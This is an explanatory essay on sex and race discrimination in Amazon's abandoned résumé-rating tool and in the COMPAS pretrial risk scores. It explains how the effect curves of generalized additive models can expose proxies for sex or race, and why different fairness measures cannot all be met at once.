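# Sex and race discrimination in hiring and pretrial risk tools, and what the effect curves of additive models can reveal

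## The two tools and how an additive model scores a person

Employers, lenders and courts use software to score people. A program takes facts about an applicant or a defendant, applies patterns found in the records of earlier people, and returns a number that a recruiter or a judge may act on. Critics have accused many such programs of treating women or black people worse. The two most common accusations concern an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon and COMPAS, a set of risk scores that American courts use. Outsiders could not read the formula for either. One proposed remedy is to score people with an additive model, which is simple enough that a person can graph every part of it and look for sex, race or something standing in for them.

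In 2014, a team in Amazon's Edinburgh engineering hub began building the company's hiring tool, a set of programs that read résumés and rated candidates from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), the Reuters article that reported this, relied on five unnamed people familiar with the work. They said the programs marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

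COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, was made by a company called Northpointe. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answered a questionnaire when they were booked into jail. The software then scored their risk of a new offence, of a violent offence and of failing to appear in court, each from 1 to 10. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were far more likely than white ones to have received a higher-risk score. Northpointe disputed the analysis but kept its calculations secret, saying they were proprietary, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. It did disclose that the 137 questions behind the scores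 included some about education and employment.

### Terms

A *feature* is a piece of information a model uses about a person, such as a word in a résumé or the number of prior arrests. The *label* is the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict. In hiring, it might be whether the company hired a past applicant, and in a bail case, whether police rearrested a released defendant within two years. Both labels only approximate what employers and judges want to know. A past hire reflects a recruiter's decision as much as the applicant's ability, and a new arrest depends on where police were looking as well as on what the defendant did.

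A *sensitive attribute* is a characteristic on which the law or ethics restricts unequal treatment, such as a job applicant's sex or a defendant's race. A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about a sensitive attribute because the two are correlated. In hiring, attendance at a women's college is an obvious proxy for sex. The ACLU's *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* says it would have counted against candidates because presumably few of Amazon's existing engineers had gone to such colleges. In a bail model, a defendant's zip code might be a proxy for race.

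A model can rely on a sensitive attribute directly, indirectly, or both. *Direct reliance* means that changing only that attribute changes the model's score, as when a hiring model rates an application differently after the recorded sex is switched. *Indirect reliance* means that scores differ between groups because the model uses proxies for the attribute. For example, a bail model that doesn't use race as an input may still give one group higher scores on average, because it counts prior arrests and police have patrolled that group's neighbourhoods more heavily.

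In US law, *disparate treatment* is treating people differently because of a sensitive attribute, as when an employer subtracts points from women's applications. *Disparate impact* is the use of a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more without adequate justification, such as requiring applicants for a desk job to pass a lifting test that most women fail. These terms correspond only loosely to direct and indirect reliance. An employer who rejects graduates of women's colleges to avoid hiring women is engaged in disparate treatment, even if the software has no field for sex. And using a proxy may be lawful if the employer can justify it on business grounds.

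### The formula

An additive model gives each feature a separate contribution and adds the contributions up. Statisticians call it a generalized additive model, or GAM. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani proposed it in the 1980s, and in symbols it reads:

g(E[y]) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fK(xK)

Here x1 to xK are one person's K features and y is the label. E[y] is the average label the model predicts for people with those features. If the label is yes or no, coded 1 and 0, this average is the probability of a yes. The constant b is the same for everybody. Each f depends on only one feature, and its graph is that feature's *effect curve*, also called a shape function. For a feature with a few categories, such as sex, the graph is a set of bars. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve must be a straight line.

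The remaining term, g, is the link function. It is needed because a sum of contributions can be any number, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. For yes/no labels, the usual choice is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, g(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). A probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, so the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Conversely, a total score s gives the probability 1 / (1 + e^−s). *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) includes a conversion table in which a total of 0 corresponds to 50%, 1 to 73.1%, 2 to 88.1% and 3 to 95.3%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7 but adds fewer percentage points as the probability approaches 100%. When the label is itself a number, such as a score from 1 to 10, the link can leave the sum unchanged, and the contributions are then in units of that score.

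### An invented bail case

Suppose a bail model has three features: age, number of prior arrests, and membership in group A or group B. It predicts whether police will arrest a released defendant again. Its constant is −0.4. The age curve is at +0.5 for a 22-year-old, and the curve for prior arrests is at +0.4 for three arrests. The bar for group A is at +0.2, and the bar for group B is at −0.15.

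| | Defendant in group A | Same defendant in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Age 22 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Three prior arrests | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Group | +0.20 | −0.15 |
| Total (log-odds) | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Predicted risk | 66.8% | 58.7% |

The pair of bars accounts for the whole gap because every other row is the same. This is direct reliance, and a reader can see it in the graph without any records of defendants or arrests. If the court releases everyone below 60%, the difference between the two bars determines whether this person is released.

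The bars are 0.35 apart, so the odds for group A are about 1.42 times the odds for group B. That ratio is the same for every defendant, but the gap in percentage points varies. For an older defendant with a clean record, whose age and arrest history together subtract 2.1, the predicted risks are 9.1% in group A and 6.6% in group B. The gap is 2.5 percentage points, compared with eight for the 22-year-old. Deleting the bars would give both versions of the 22-year-old a risk of 62.2%, but it would not reduce indirect reliance, because the curve for prior arrests would remain.

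The values +0.2 and −0.15 could equally have been +0.35 and 0, because raising a curve by some amount and lowering the constant by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. Caruana and colleagues therefore by convention subtract from each curve its average over the training data, so that every curve averages zero and the constant sets the overall level. A value above zero then raises the risk relative to the average of the data, and a value below zero lowers it. The convention also lets a developer remove a curve without changing the average score.

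Centring makes the height of each bar depend on the groups' shares of the training data. In the invented model, the two bars average zero only if group A makes up three-sevenths of the data. If group A made up 90%, the same gap would appear as +0.035 and −0.315, and a hasty reader might conclude that the model hardly affects A and favours B. The distance between the bars is the relevant quantity when checking for discrimination, because the zero line only marks the average of the people in the data. If most of the résumés came from men, that average would be close to the men's bar.

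### Why the curves are the model

*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes how each curve works as a lookup table at prediction time. The program finds the person's value on the horizontal axis, takes the height of the curve there, and adds it to the total. Someone with a printout of the graphs and a calculator would get the same answer as the software, up to the precision of the printing. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) therefore calls the graphs an exact description of how the model computes a prediction.

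They contrast this with methods such as LIME, which explain a complicated model by fitting a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single prediction. Such an explanation can misdescribe the model, whereas an effect curve always describes its own model exactly, though it may well be wrong about the world. This exactness covers only the additive model itself. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained an additive model to imitate COMPAS scores, and its curves are exact for the imitation but describe COMPAS only as far as the imitation is faithful. Agarwal and colleagues add that an additive model is readable only if its features are.

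### Fitting the curves

The formula does not say how to find the curves, and the choice of method affects what a reader will see in them.

The classical method uses splines, smooth curves built as weighted sums of simpler curves. With enough of these simpler curves, a spline could fit every random variation in the data, so the fitting procedure penalises bending. Simpson (2024), in *Gratia*, gives the standard method. For a yes/no label, it chooses the weights that maximise the log-likelihood (a measure of how probable the model makes the outcomes that occurred) minus a penalty of ½ λ ∫ f″(x)² dx for each curve. The second derivative f″ measures bending, so a straight line has no penalty. The smoothing parameter λ, which the software normally also estimates from the data, controls the strength of the penalty. When λ is very large, every curve becomes a straight line and the model becomes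 logistic regression. Splines have well-understood error bands, but they handle sudden jumps badly. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found an example in intensive-care records. Someone had filled in missing blood-oxygen readings with the average value, 332, and the patients with missing readings were mostly the healthier ones, so the risk of death drops sharply at exactly 332. The spline could not follow the drop, so it was distorted from 300 to 600 and understated the risk of other patients in that range.

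Boosted trees handle jumps well. A small decision tree that uses only age splits the age range into a few pieces and gives each a value, so its curve is a crude staircase. The Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM, builds its curves from many such trees. It fits a small tree on the first feature to whatever error remains, adds a small fraction of that tree to the model, moves on to the second feature, and keeps cycling through all the features. For best results, Nori and colleagues recommend 5,000 cycles and a learning rate (the fraction of each tree that is added) of 0.01. Adding up all the trees for one feature gives that feature's curve, a staircase with many fine steps. The strict rotation and small fractions are meant to keep the order of the features from mattering and to share credit more evenly among correlated features. EBM also repeats the procedure on random resamples of the data,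 averages the results (bagging), and uses the spread between resamples for error bars.

Neural additive models replace each step-shaped curve built from trees with a small neural network that receives only one feature. The networks train together, and the model adds up their outputs. After training, a developer can plot each network's output against its input to get the feature's curve. Agarwal and colleagues found that standard networks, like splines, tended to produce smooth curves and miss sharp jumps. They therefore introduced a unit that computes a function of e^w(x − b), so that a modest change in the weight w makes the slope very steep. These units overfit easily, so the researchers used several forms of regularisation. The main benefit of the networks is flexibility, for example in predicting several outcomes at once.

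The accuracy ranking of additive models has changed over the years. Caruana and colleagues found a spline model little better than logistic regression on their medical data and clearly less accurate than boosted trees. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) reported that EBMs did well, while neural additive models barely improved on classical GAMs and did worse on some datasets. More recently, the spline model in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) ranked in the top third of about thirty methods across 300 datasets, alongside the leading black-box methods. So a developer today gives up little accuracy by choosing a readable model for tabular data. But equally accurate models can have different curves, as Chang and colleagues found for race.

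The strong spline model of 2026 adds *pairwise terms* to the plain formula. Each is a contribution fij(xi, xj) that depends on two features jointly and can be drawn as a heat map. In a bail model, three prior arrests might affect the score differently at age 20 than at age 60, which the sum of an age curve and an arrests curve cannot express. Caruana and colleagues fit the single curves first, search the remaining error for pairs that help, and keep the best few. Their pneumonia model kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs. A pairwise term for group and prior arrests could make the same record count more heavily against one group even when the bars for group look level, so anyone inspecting such a model for discrimination has to read the heat maps as well as the curves.

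### Where the reading of curves began

The practice of searching effect curves for faults comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) But another method, which produced readable rules, generated the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

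The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. But they had no way to find out what else the networks had learned, so they chose the less accurate logistic regression for use on patients.

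Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted an additive model with boosted trees and pairwise terms. It reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression and the 0.846 of a random forest, a standard black-box method. Its asthma term also lowered the predicted risk of death. This time the fault was visible on a graph, and the researchers could set the term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk.

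They already knew to look for asthma, so finding it again is weak evidence for the method. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for the same reason, and these findings are better evidence because nobody on the 1990s project had noticed either. Other oddities remain unresolved, such as the jumps in the age curve at about 67 and 86. The researchers suggest retirement as the reason for the first jump, but they cannot say whether the second occurs because doctors treat the very old differently or because the model is wrong. They warn against reading any of the curves as cause and effect, because the curves can change when someone adds or removes a correlated feature.

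The asthma bars stood out because doctors know that asthma is dangerous in a pneumonia patient. People have less of that kind of knowledge about hiring and bail. Nobody can say from experience how high the bar for a particular hobby on a résumé should be, although even a non-expert would see a problem with a bar for the word "women's".

Repairing curves by hand has since become a practice of its own. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, an editor in which doctors reshape a curve on screen. A physician on the team used it on a sepsis model trained on the records of 26,564 children and flattened a dip in predicted risk between 103 and 104°F, fearing it would make feverish children look healthier than they were. The editor also shows what else the affected patients have in common, because an edit can affect a group that nobody had in mind. For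 example, a change to the curve for the oldest patients affects more women than men, because women live longer.

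## Testimony from inside Amazon: the recruiting tool that marked down women

Amazon never released its recruiting tool, so nobody outside the company could graph its weights or run a test résumé through it. Almost everything the public knows about it comes from five unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters. Their account is precise on only some points, and parts of it come from a single person.

### What the insiders described

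The Edinburgh team, which grew to about a dozen people, wanted software that could crawl the web and spot people worth recruiting. One insider told Dastin that the ideal was an engine that would take 100 résumés and return the top five, whom Amazon would then hire. The team built 500 models for specific job functions and locations, and trained each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. These résumés had been sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men.

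By 2015, Amazon had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models penalised the word "women's" in phrases such as "women's chess club captain". They also marked down graduates of two colleges, which the insiders did not name. The models gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants shared, such as writing various kinds of code. One person said the models favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

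Engineers edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms they had found, but the insiders said the models could still discriminate in other ways. The tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with results that seemed almost random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. One insider said Amazon still used a much reduced version for chores such as removing duplicate profiles from databases. Another said a new team in Edinburgh was trying again, with a focus on diversity.

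Amazon declined to comment on the tool in an early version of Dastin's article. In a later version it said, without further explanation, that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". The insiders said that recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied solely on the rankings. The two accounts are compatible if Amazon meant that no recruiter judged an applicant by the star rating. But a ranking can affect hiring even if recruiters don't rely on it alone, because a recruiter may never open a résumé on the tenth page of results.

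The trade magazine Recruiter reported in *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018), without naming a source, that the tool never got beyond a trial phase. It also reported that Amazon dropped the project for many reasons, including that the tool never returned strong candidates. Neither article identifies a woman who lost an interview or a job because of the tool.

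### What later accounts added

Amazon published no code, data or error rates. Dastin's article does not report what type of model Amazon built, how large the penalty on "women's" was, how many models had it, or how anyone discovered it.

Later accounts are often more definite than the insiders were. The ACLU wrote that Amazon cancelled the project after just a year, and Silicon Republic also dated the end of the team to 2015, the year Amazon noticed the problem. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) says the tool filtered out graduates of women's colleges, but the insiders described lower scores, not rejections. According to Meyer (2018), in *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System*, the team decided that it was impossible to stop the system from finding new ways to discriminate, whereas the insiders had said only that they could not rule this out. The title of Privacy International's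 *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* implies three years of use, which Amazon denies and the insiders did not allege.

Another addition, which matters more for understanding the tool, is the claim that men were more likely to be hired. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, write that the model learned this from hiring records. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, likewise name unequal hiring rates as the main cause. Dastin reported that most of the résumés came from men, which doesn't establish that men who applied were more likely to be hired. The ACLU gives another version, in which the software received the résumés of Amazon's existing engineers and looked for similar ones. These accounts are guesses about the label the model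 was trained on, and the explanation of why it marked down women depends on which is right.

### How a model can penalise women without knowing anyone's sex

Suppose the label was whether the company hired the applicant. In an invented example, a company has 10,000 old résumés, 9,000 from men and 1,000 from women. Its recruiters hired 10% of the men and 5% of the women. The developers delete names and sex from the records before training. The word "women's" appears on 100 résumés, all from women, and the recruiters ignored it.

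| | Résumés | Hired | Hiring rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "women's" | 100 | 5 | 5.0% |
| Without "women's" | 9,900 | 945 | 9.5% |

Fitting the model adjusts each term's contribution until the predicted number of hires among résumés with that term matches the recorded number. If "women's" is the only feature, its bar ends up 0.70 below the bar for résumés without it, which halves the predicted odds of being hired. The same happens, more weakly, to any other term that women use more often than men.

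If the developers had left sex in the data, the model would have shown a gap of 0.75 between the bars for men and women. It would have given the word "women's" no weight, because the word made no difference to the recruiters. When the sex field was deleted, the model penalized words such as "women's" instead.

The shortage of women among the applicants doesn't produce this result by itself. If the recruiters had hired 10% of each group, the 100 résumés with "women's" would include ten hires, and the two bars would be level even though nine résumés in ten came from men. So if Amazon's models predicted hiring decisions, the penalty suggests that applicants with "women's" on their résumés had been hired less often than applicants with otherwise similar résumés.

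Chance could also be part of the explanation, at least for the colleges. If 12 graduates of a small college had applied and each had a 10% chance of being hired, there would be a 28% probability that the company hired none of them, and a model with no limit on its weights would then give the college a very large negative weight. Developers usually limit such extremes by penalising large weights, but Amazon's team had divided its work among 500 models, and some of them may have had few examples of any one college.

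If the tool instead scored people by their resemblance to past applicants or current engineers, as the ACLU supposed, the shortage of women in that group would be enough to lower the score of a résumé containing "women's". Few of the reference résumés would contain the word, so it would make a new résumé look less typical. Dastin wrote that the models observed patterns in résumés submitted to the company, which fits either kind of label.

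Learning from hiring decisions would also account for the weak weights on programming skills. Nearly everyone who applies for a software job lists some programming languages, so those terms can't help separate successful applicants from unsuccessful ones the way more variable terms, such as verbs, can. This might also explain some of the unqualified recommendations. A model trained on applicants who could almost all program would learn to give programming little weight, and it would then do badly on a crawl of the web, where many people can't program. The insiders blamed problems with the data but did not go into this much detail.

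The penalty also would not show why women had done worse, if they had. Weerts and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons, and the bar for "women's" could be the same height under either. Recruiters may have undervalued good female candidates, in which case the records mismeasure ability and the model copies the error. Or society may have discouraged women from technical careers, so that fewer suitable women applied.

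### What a reader of the bars would have found

If each of the 500 models had been additive over terms, each term would have been a yes/no feature. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) points out that an additive model with only yes/no features is a linear model. Each term's effect would therefore be a single step from the score without the term to the score with it, rather than a curve. If a bar showed each step, with the score without the term set to zero, the bar for "women's" would be below zero.

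The penalty on the word "women's" would take about a minute to find among an additive model's terms. Anyone worried about sex discrimination would look up the obvious words first, and the list of gender-indicating words that Parasurama and Sedoc use, from "woman" to "saleswoman", has only 29 entries. The penalties on the two colleges would take slightly longer to find, because somebody would have to check the terms against a list of women's colleges. Weerts and colleagues suggest that EU courts might treat attendance at such a college as inseparable from sex, as they have treated pregnancy, which would leave an employer almost no way to justify the penalty.

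Another way to search is to sort the bars by size. *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2023) shows the terms with the largest weights in an additive model of film reviews, so that a user can check them against prior knowledge. Most looked sensible. For example, "not very" counted as negative. In a résumé model, however, job titles and rare technical terms might have the largest bars, and "women's" might be some way down the list.

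The remaining bars are much harder to review, because 500 models with 50,000 terms each would have 25 million of them. At one second per bar, reading nonstop, a single model would take 14 hours and the whole set 289 days. Using phrases as well would add more bars. In one of Singh and colleagues' datasets, 2,313 training examples contained 7,169 different words and 39,597 different three-word phrases, and 91% of those phrases appeared only once. With phrases, a penalty on women might be divided among "women's chess", "women's rugby" and dozens of others.

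Most of the terms that reveal sex look harmless, so more patience would not solve this. Parasurama and Sedoc measured how much ordinary résumé language reveals about an applicant's sex, using 709,000 résumés from eight American IT firms. They paired men with women of similar experience, education and skills, which left 174,000 résumés from each sex. They then trained models to tell the two groups apart. Logistic regression over words reached an AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing. Removing names and other identifiers lowered it to 0.78, and removing the 29 gender words lowered it to 0.75. Removing hobbies as well made almost no difference.

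They then switched to a neural language model, which reached 0.82 on the same stripped text, and deleted the terms it relied on most:

| Terms deleted | AUC for guessing sex |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 |

Even these figures probably understate the problem, because the researchers did not retrain the model after each deletion, and a retrained model could have made better use of the remaining words. They could delete about 10,000 terms before a separate model that predicted callbacks from employers performed worse. Deleting more terms to hide sex also removed information about who would get a callback.

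Some of the terms that revealed sex are easy to interpret. "Wellesley", the name of a women's college, pointed to a woman, and "scout" to a man. But "planned", "arranged" and "studied" also pointed to women, and "overhauled" and "surpassed" to men. Neither "executed" nor "captured" is among the twenty most male verbs, though the firms and the kind of model were different from Amazon's. A hiring model would penalise "arranged" only if past decisions had gone against people who used it. Even then, the word's bar would probably be small, and a reader would have no particular reason to examine it.

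Some such bars might be justified. *The Resume Paradox* (Minot, Maier and colleagues, 2023) compared the words on men's and women's résumés within the same occupation. Among software developers, "tests" and "requirements" were more common on women's résumés and "embedded" and "hardware" on men's, probably because more of the women worked in quality assurance and more of the men worked on software close to the hardware. In a model for hiring hardware engineers, a bar above zero for "embedded" may reflect the needs of the job, a past preference for men, or some of both, and we can't tell which from its height.

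Differences in wording can persist even when men and women have identical qualifications. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had large language models write German résumés from 30 real applicant profiles, using each profile with 40 different names. Even after the researchers removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles, logistic regression over single words reliably identified the résumés written for men, mostly from choices between synonyms. Almost anyone reading a chart of the word effects would dismiss a bar for one of these synonyms as noise.

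The engineers' repair would have run into the same difficulty. In an additive model, they could have set the bar for "women's" to zero, which would leave any other penalties on women in place. Or they could have deleted the word and retrained the model, which might have increased the other penalties. If many of the women who wrote "women's" also wrote "softball", the two words would share the penalty at first, and the penalty for "softball" would grow once "women's" was removed. Dastin does not report which method they used.

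Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, tried deletion with retraining on 8,992 letters for applicants to a medical residency. They replaced names, pronouns and other explicit signs of sex, then removed the words that most strongly indicated it, and report that the retrained models still predicted sex better than chance. This is weak support, because accuracy was at most 68% even before the second step, and a model that always predicted "man" would have done about as well, since 69% of the letters were for men.

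The Amazon team may have been able to read each word's effect directly from the model. Logistic regression over word counts, a kind of additive model, was a standard way of scoring text in 2014. The insiders could name individual words and the direction of their effect, and the engineers could neutralise them one at a time, which is easiest when each word has its own weight. They could also have found the words in a black-box model by deleting them from test résumés and watching the score. But if the models were additive, Amazon's engineers had already tried something close to shape inspection, and they caught "women's" and two colleges but could not say what else was there.

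Many small penalties can add up to a visible gap between the average total scores of men and women, so comparing those averages avoids the need to read the terms one by one. Dastin does not say whether the team made this comparison. Amazon has since said it uses machine learning to advance some applicants for certain roles without waiting for a recruiter to read their résumés, and that it monitors whether outcomes are comparable across gender and race. Its description includes no figures from that monitoring.

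## Outcome records: COMPAS scores compared with later arrests

Outsiders had much more data on COMPAS than on Amazon's hiring tool. The COMPAS formula was secret, but Florida's open-records law let ProPublica's reporters obtain thousands of scores and compare them with the defendants' later arrests. They concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe and three outside researchers used the same records to argue that it was not. Both sides' calculations were correct, and they could disagree because of arithmetic that applies to any risk tool.

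### The scales and their inputs

Hundreds of American jurisdictions use COMPAS, which is made by Northpointe (now called equivant). Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, describes 43 scales, some of which predict behaviour while others identify needs that a programme might address. Each risk scale uses its own selection from the 137 questions, which cover criminal history, social environment, personality and attitudes. The software adds up a raw score and ranks it against a reference population to give a score from 1 to 10, so a score of 8 does not mean an 80% chance of a new offence. Northpointe normally labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

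The company has published the variables in each risk scale but not their weights. The scale for violent offences has five inputs: history of violence, history of noncompliance, problems with work or education, current age, and age at first arrest. Race is not among the stated inputs. If the list is complete, COMPAS does not use race directly, but several of these inputs could be proxies for it.

Broward defendants received three scores. ProPublica studied the two for general and violent recidivism (committing a new offence). It did not study the third, which comes from a separate scale that Northpointe built for the pretrial stage and predicts failures such as missing a court date. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp objected in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that Northpointe had developed the recidivism scales for people under supervision after their cases ended. Their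 objection is a reason not to blame the tool's design for everything that happened in Broward, but it also criticizes the county, which was using these scales on people awaiting trial.

### ProPublica's comparison

The sheriff's office supplied scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014, of whom 11,757 were scored before trial. Reporters matched the scores to court records by name and date of birth, and a check of 400 random cases found errors in 3.75%. They counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. For the main comparison, they kept 7,214 people and treated any medium or high score as a prediction of a new arrest. According to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies took more interest in those scores than in low ones.

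| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the tool marked as high risk. It was 44.8% for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.5% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool marked as low risk. It was lower for black defendants (28.0%) than for white defendants (47.7%). On the violence scale, the false positive rates were 38% for black defendants and 18% for white defendants. That scale was much less reliable, since only one in five of the people it marked as high risk had a new arrest for a violent crime.

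To test whether black defendants scored higher because they had longer records or were younger, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants. The regression used race, sex, age band, number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the person was later arrested again to predict who got a medium or high score. The coefficient for black defendants was 0.477, which means their odds of a medium or high score were 1.6 times those of otherwise similar white defendants.

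ProPublica reported this result as "45 percent more likely", which is accurate only for a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest. In the regression, his chance of a medium or high score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is black. With ten prior offences, the chances would be 76% and 84%, a relative increase of only a tenth. The corresponding figure for the violence scale, 77%, has the same limitation.

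Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, ran a similar test on only the defendants who were not arrested again. In this group, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of a medium or high score that white defendants had, and 1.7 times the odds after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and type of charge. The gap also appeared among people with few or no prior offences and among those charged only with misdemeanours.

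Neither regression shows that COMPAS used race. They adjust for a handful of characteristics, but the tool had answers to many more questions. For example, if black defendants more often reported trouble finding work, and COMPAS added points for that, those points would appear in the regressions as an effect of race. Critics have also argued that such analyses assume the wrong shape for the effect of age, such as a straight line.

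### The replies

ProPublica had calculated what share of the people with no new arrest had scored high. In Northpointe's reply, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan instead calculated what share of the people who scored high had no new arrest. That share was 37% for black defendants and 41% for white defendants. This rough equality is called *predictive parity*, which means that people marked as high risk have the outcome equally often in every group. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had left out overall accuracy, which was 64% for black defendants and 67% for white defendants.

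Flores and colleagues borrowed a standard from educational testing, under which a test is biased if the same score predicts different results for different groups. They kept the 5,278 black and white defendants in ProPublica's regression file and compared the share with a new arrest at each level of risk:

| COMPAS level | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
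| High | 73% | 75% |
| All | 39% | 52% |

The AUC was also nearly the same, at 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for black ones. In a regression that included age, sex and the score from 1 to 10, race no longer made a significant difference to the odds of a new arrest. The six-point gap among low scorers may therefore exist partly because black defendants in that band had more 3s and 4s and fewer 1s. If COMPAS erred here, it slightly understated how often police would arrest black defendants again.

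They also objected that ProPublica had counted medium scores as high. Counting only scores of 8 and above, they found false positive rates of 14% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. This cut-off wrongly marks far fewer people as high risk, but the disparity remains, and the ratio between the two groups' rates rises from just under two to nearly three. The stricter cut-off also misses 62% of the black defendants and 80% of the white defendants who had a new arrest. ProPublica had already published almost the same false positive rates for high scores alone.

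### Why both findings hold

Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected. In a group of N people, a fraction p, called the group's *base rate*, will have a new arrest. The tool correctly marks pN(1 − FNR) people as high risk, where FNR is the false negative rate. It wrongly marks (1 − p)N × FPR people as high risk, where FPR is the false positive rate.

The *positive predictive value*, or PPV, is the share of marked people who do have a new arrest. The number of people wrongly marked, divided by the number correctly marked, is therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV. Writing the same ratio with the two counts above gives:

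(1 − p) × FPR / (p × (1 − FNR)) = (1 − PPV)/PPV

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The Broward figures fit:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, p | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| p/(1 − p) | 1.059 | 0.649 |
| PPV | 63.0% | 59.1% |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.588 | 0.691 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.720 | 0.523 |
| Product: false positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |

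The figures have to fit the formula, because it follows from the definitions and holds for any table of this kind. It shows that if two groups have the same PPV but different base rates (p), they cannot also have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Northpointe defended COMPAS by citing its equal PPV, and ProPublica criticized it for unequal false positive and false negative rates. With base rates of 51% and 39%, only a perfect tool could have met both standards.

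A developer can choose which inequality to accept. If black defendants had the same PPV and false positive rate as white defendants, the formula implies that the tool would miss about 68% of the black defendants who went on to have a new arrest. If they instead had both of the white error rates, 70% of the black defendants marked as high risk would have a new arrest, compared with 59% of the white ones. A developer could move towards that second result by setting a higher cut-off for black defendants. Chouldechova thinks this may sometimes be the best option, but it would make the decision rely directly on race.

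Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that needs no cut-off. They treat each score as a probability and set three conditions. The first is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 30% have the outcome. The other two are that the average score is the same in both groups among people with the outcome and, separately, among people without it. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

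To prove this, let x be the average score of people without a new arrest and y the average score of people with one, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate p, so p = p·y + (1 − p)·x. Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = x/(1 − y). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. The only exception is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that meeting the three conditions approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

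The theorem makes no assumption about how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to judges' own estimates as well as to software, including additive models. A calibrated additive model with no bars for race, and with curves that every reader accepted, would still fail one of the balance conditions in Broward. Other tools have shown similar gaps. ProPublica cites a 2006 study by Whiteacre, which found that the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, a rival product, wrongly classified 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white people.

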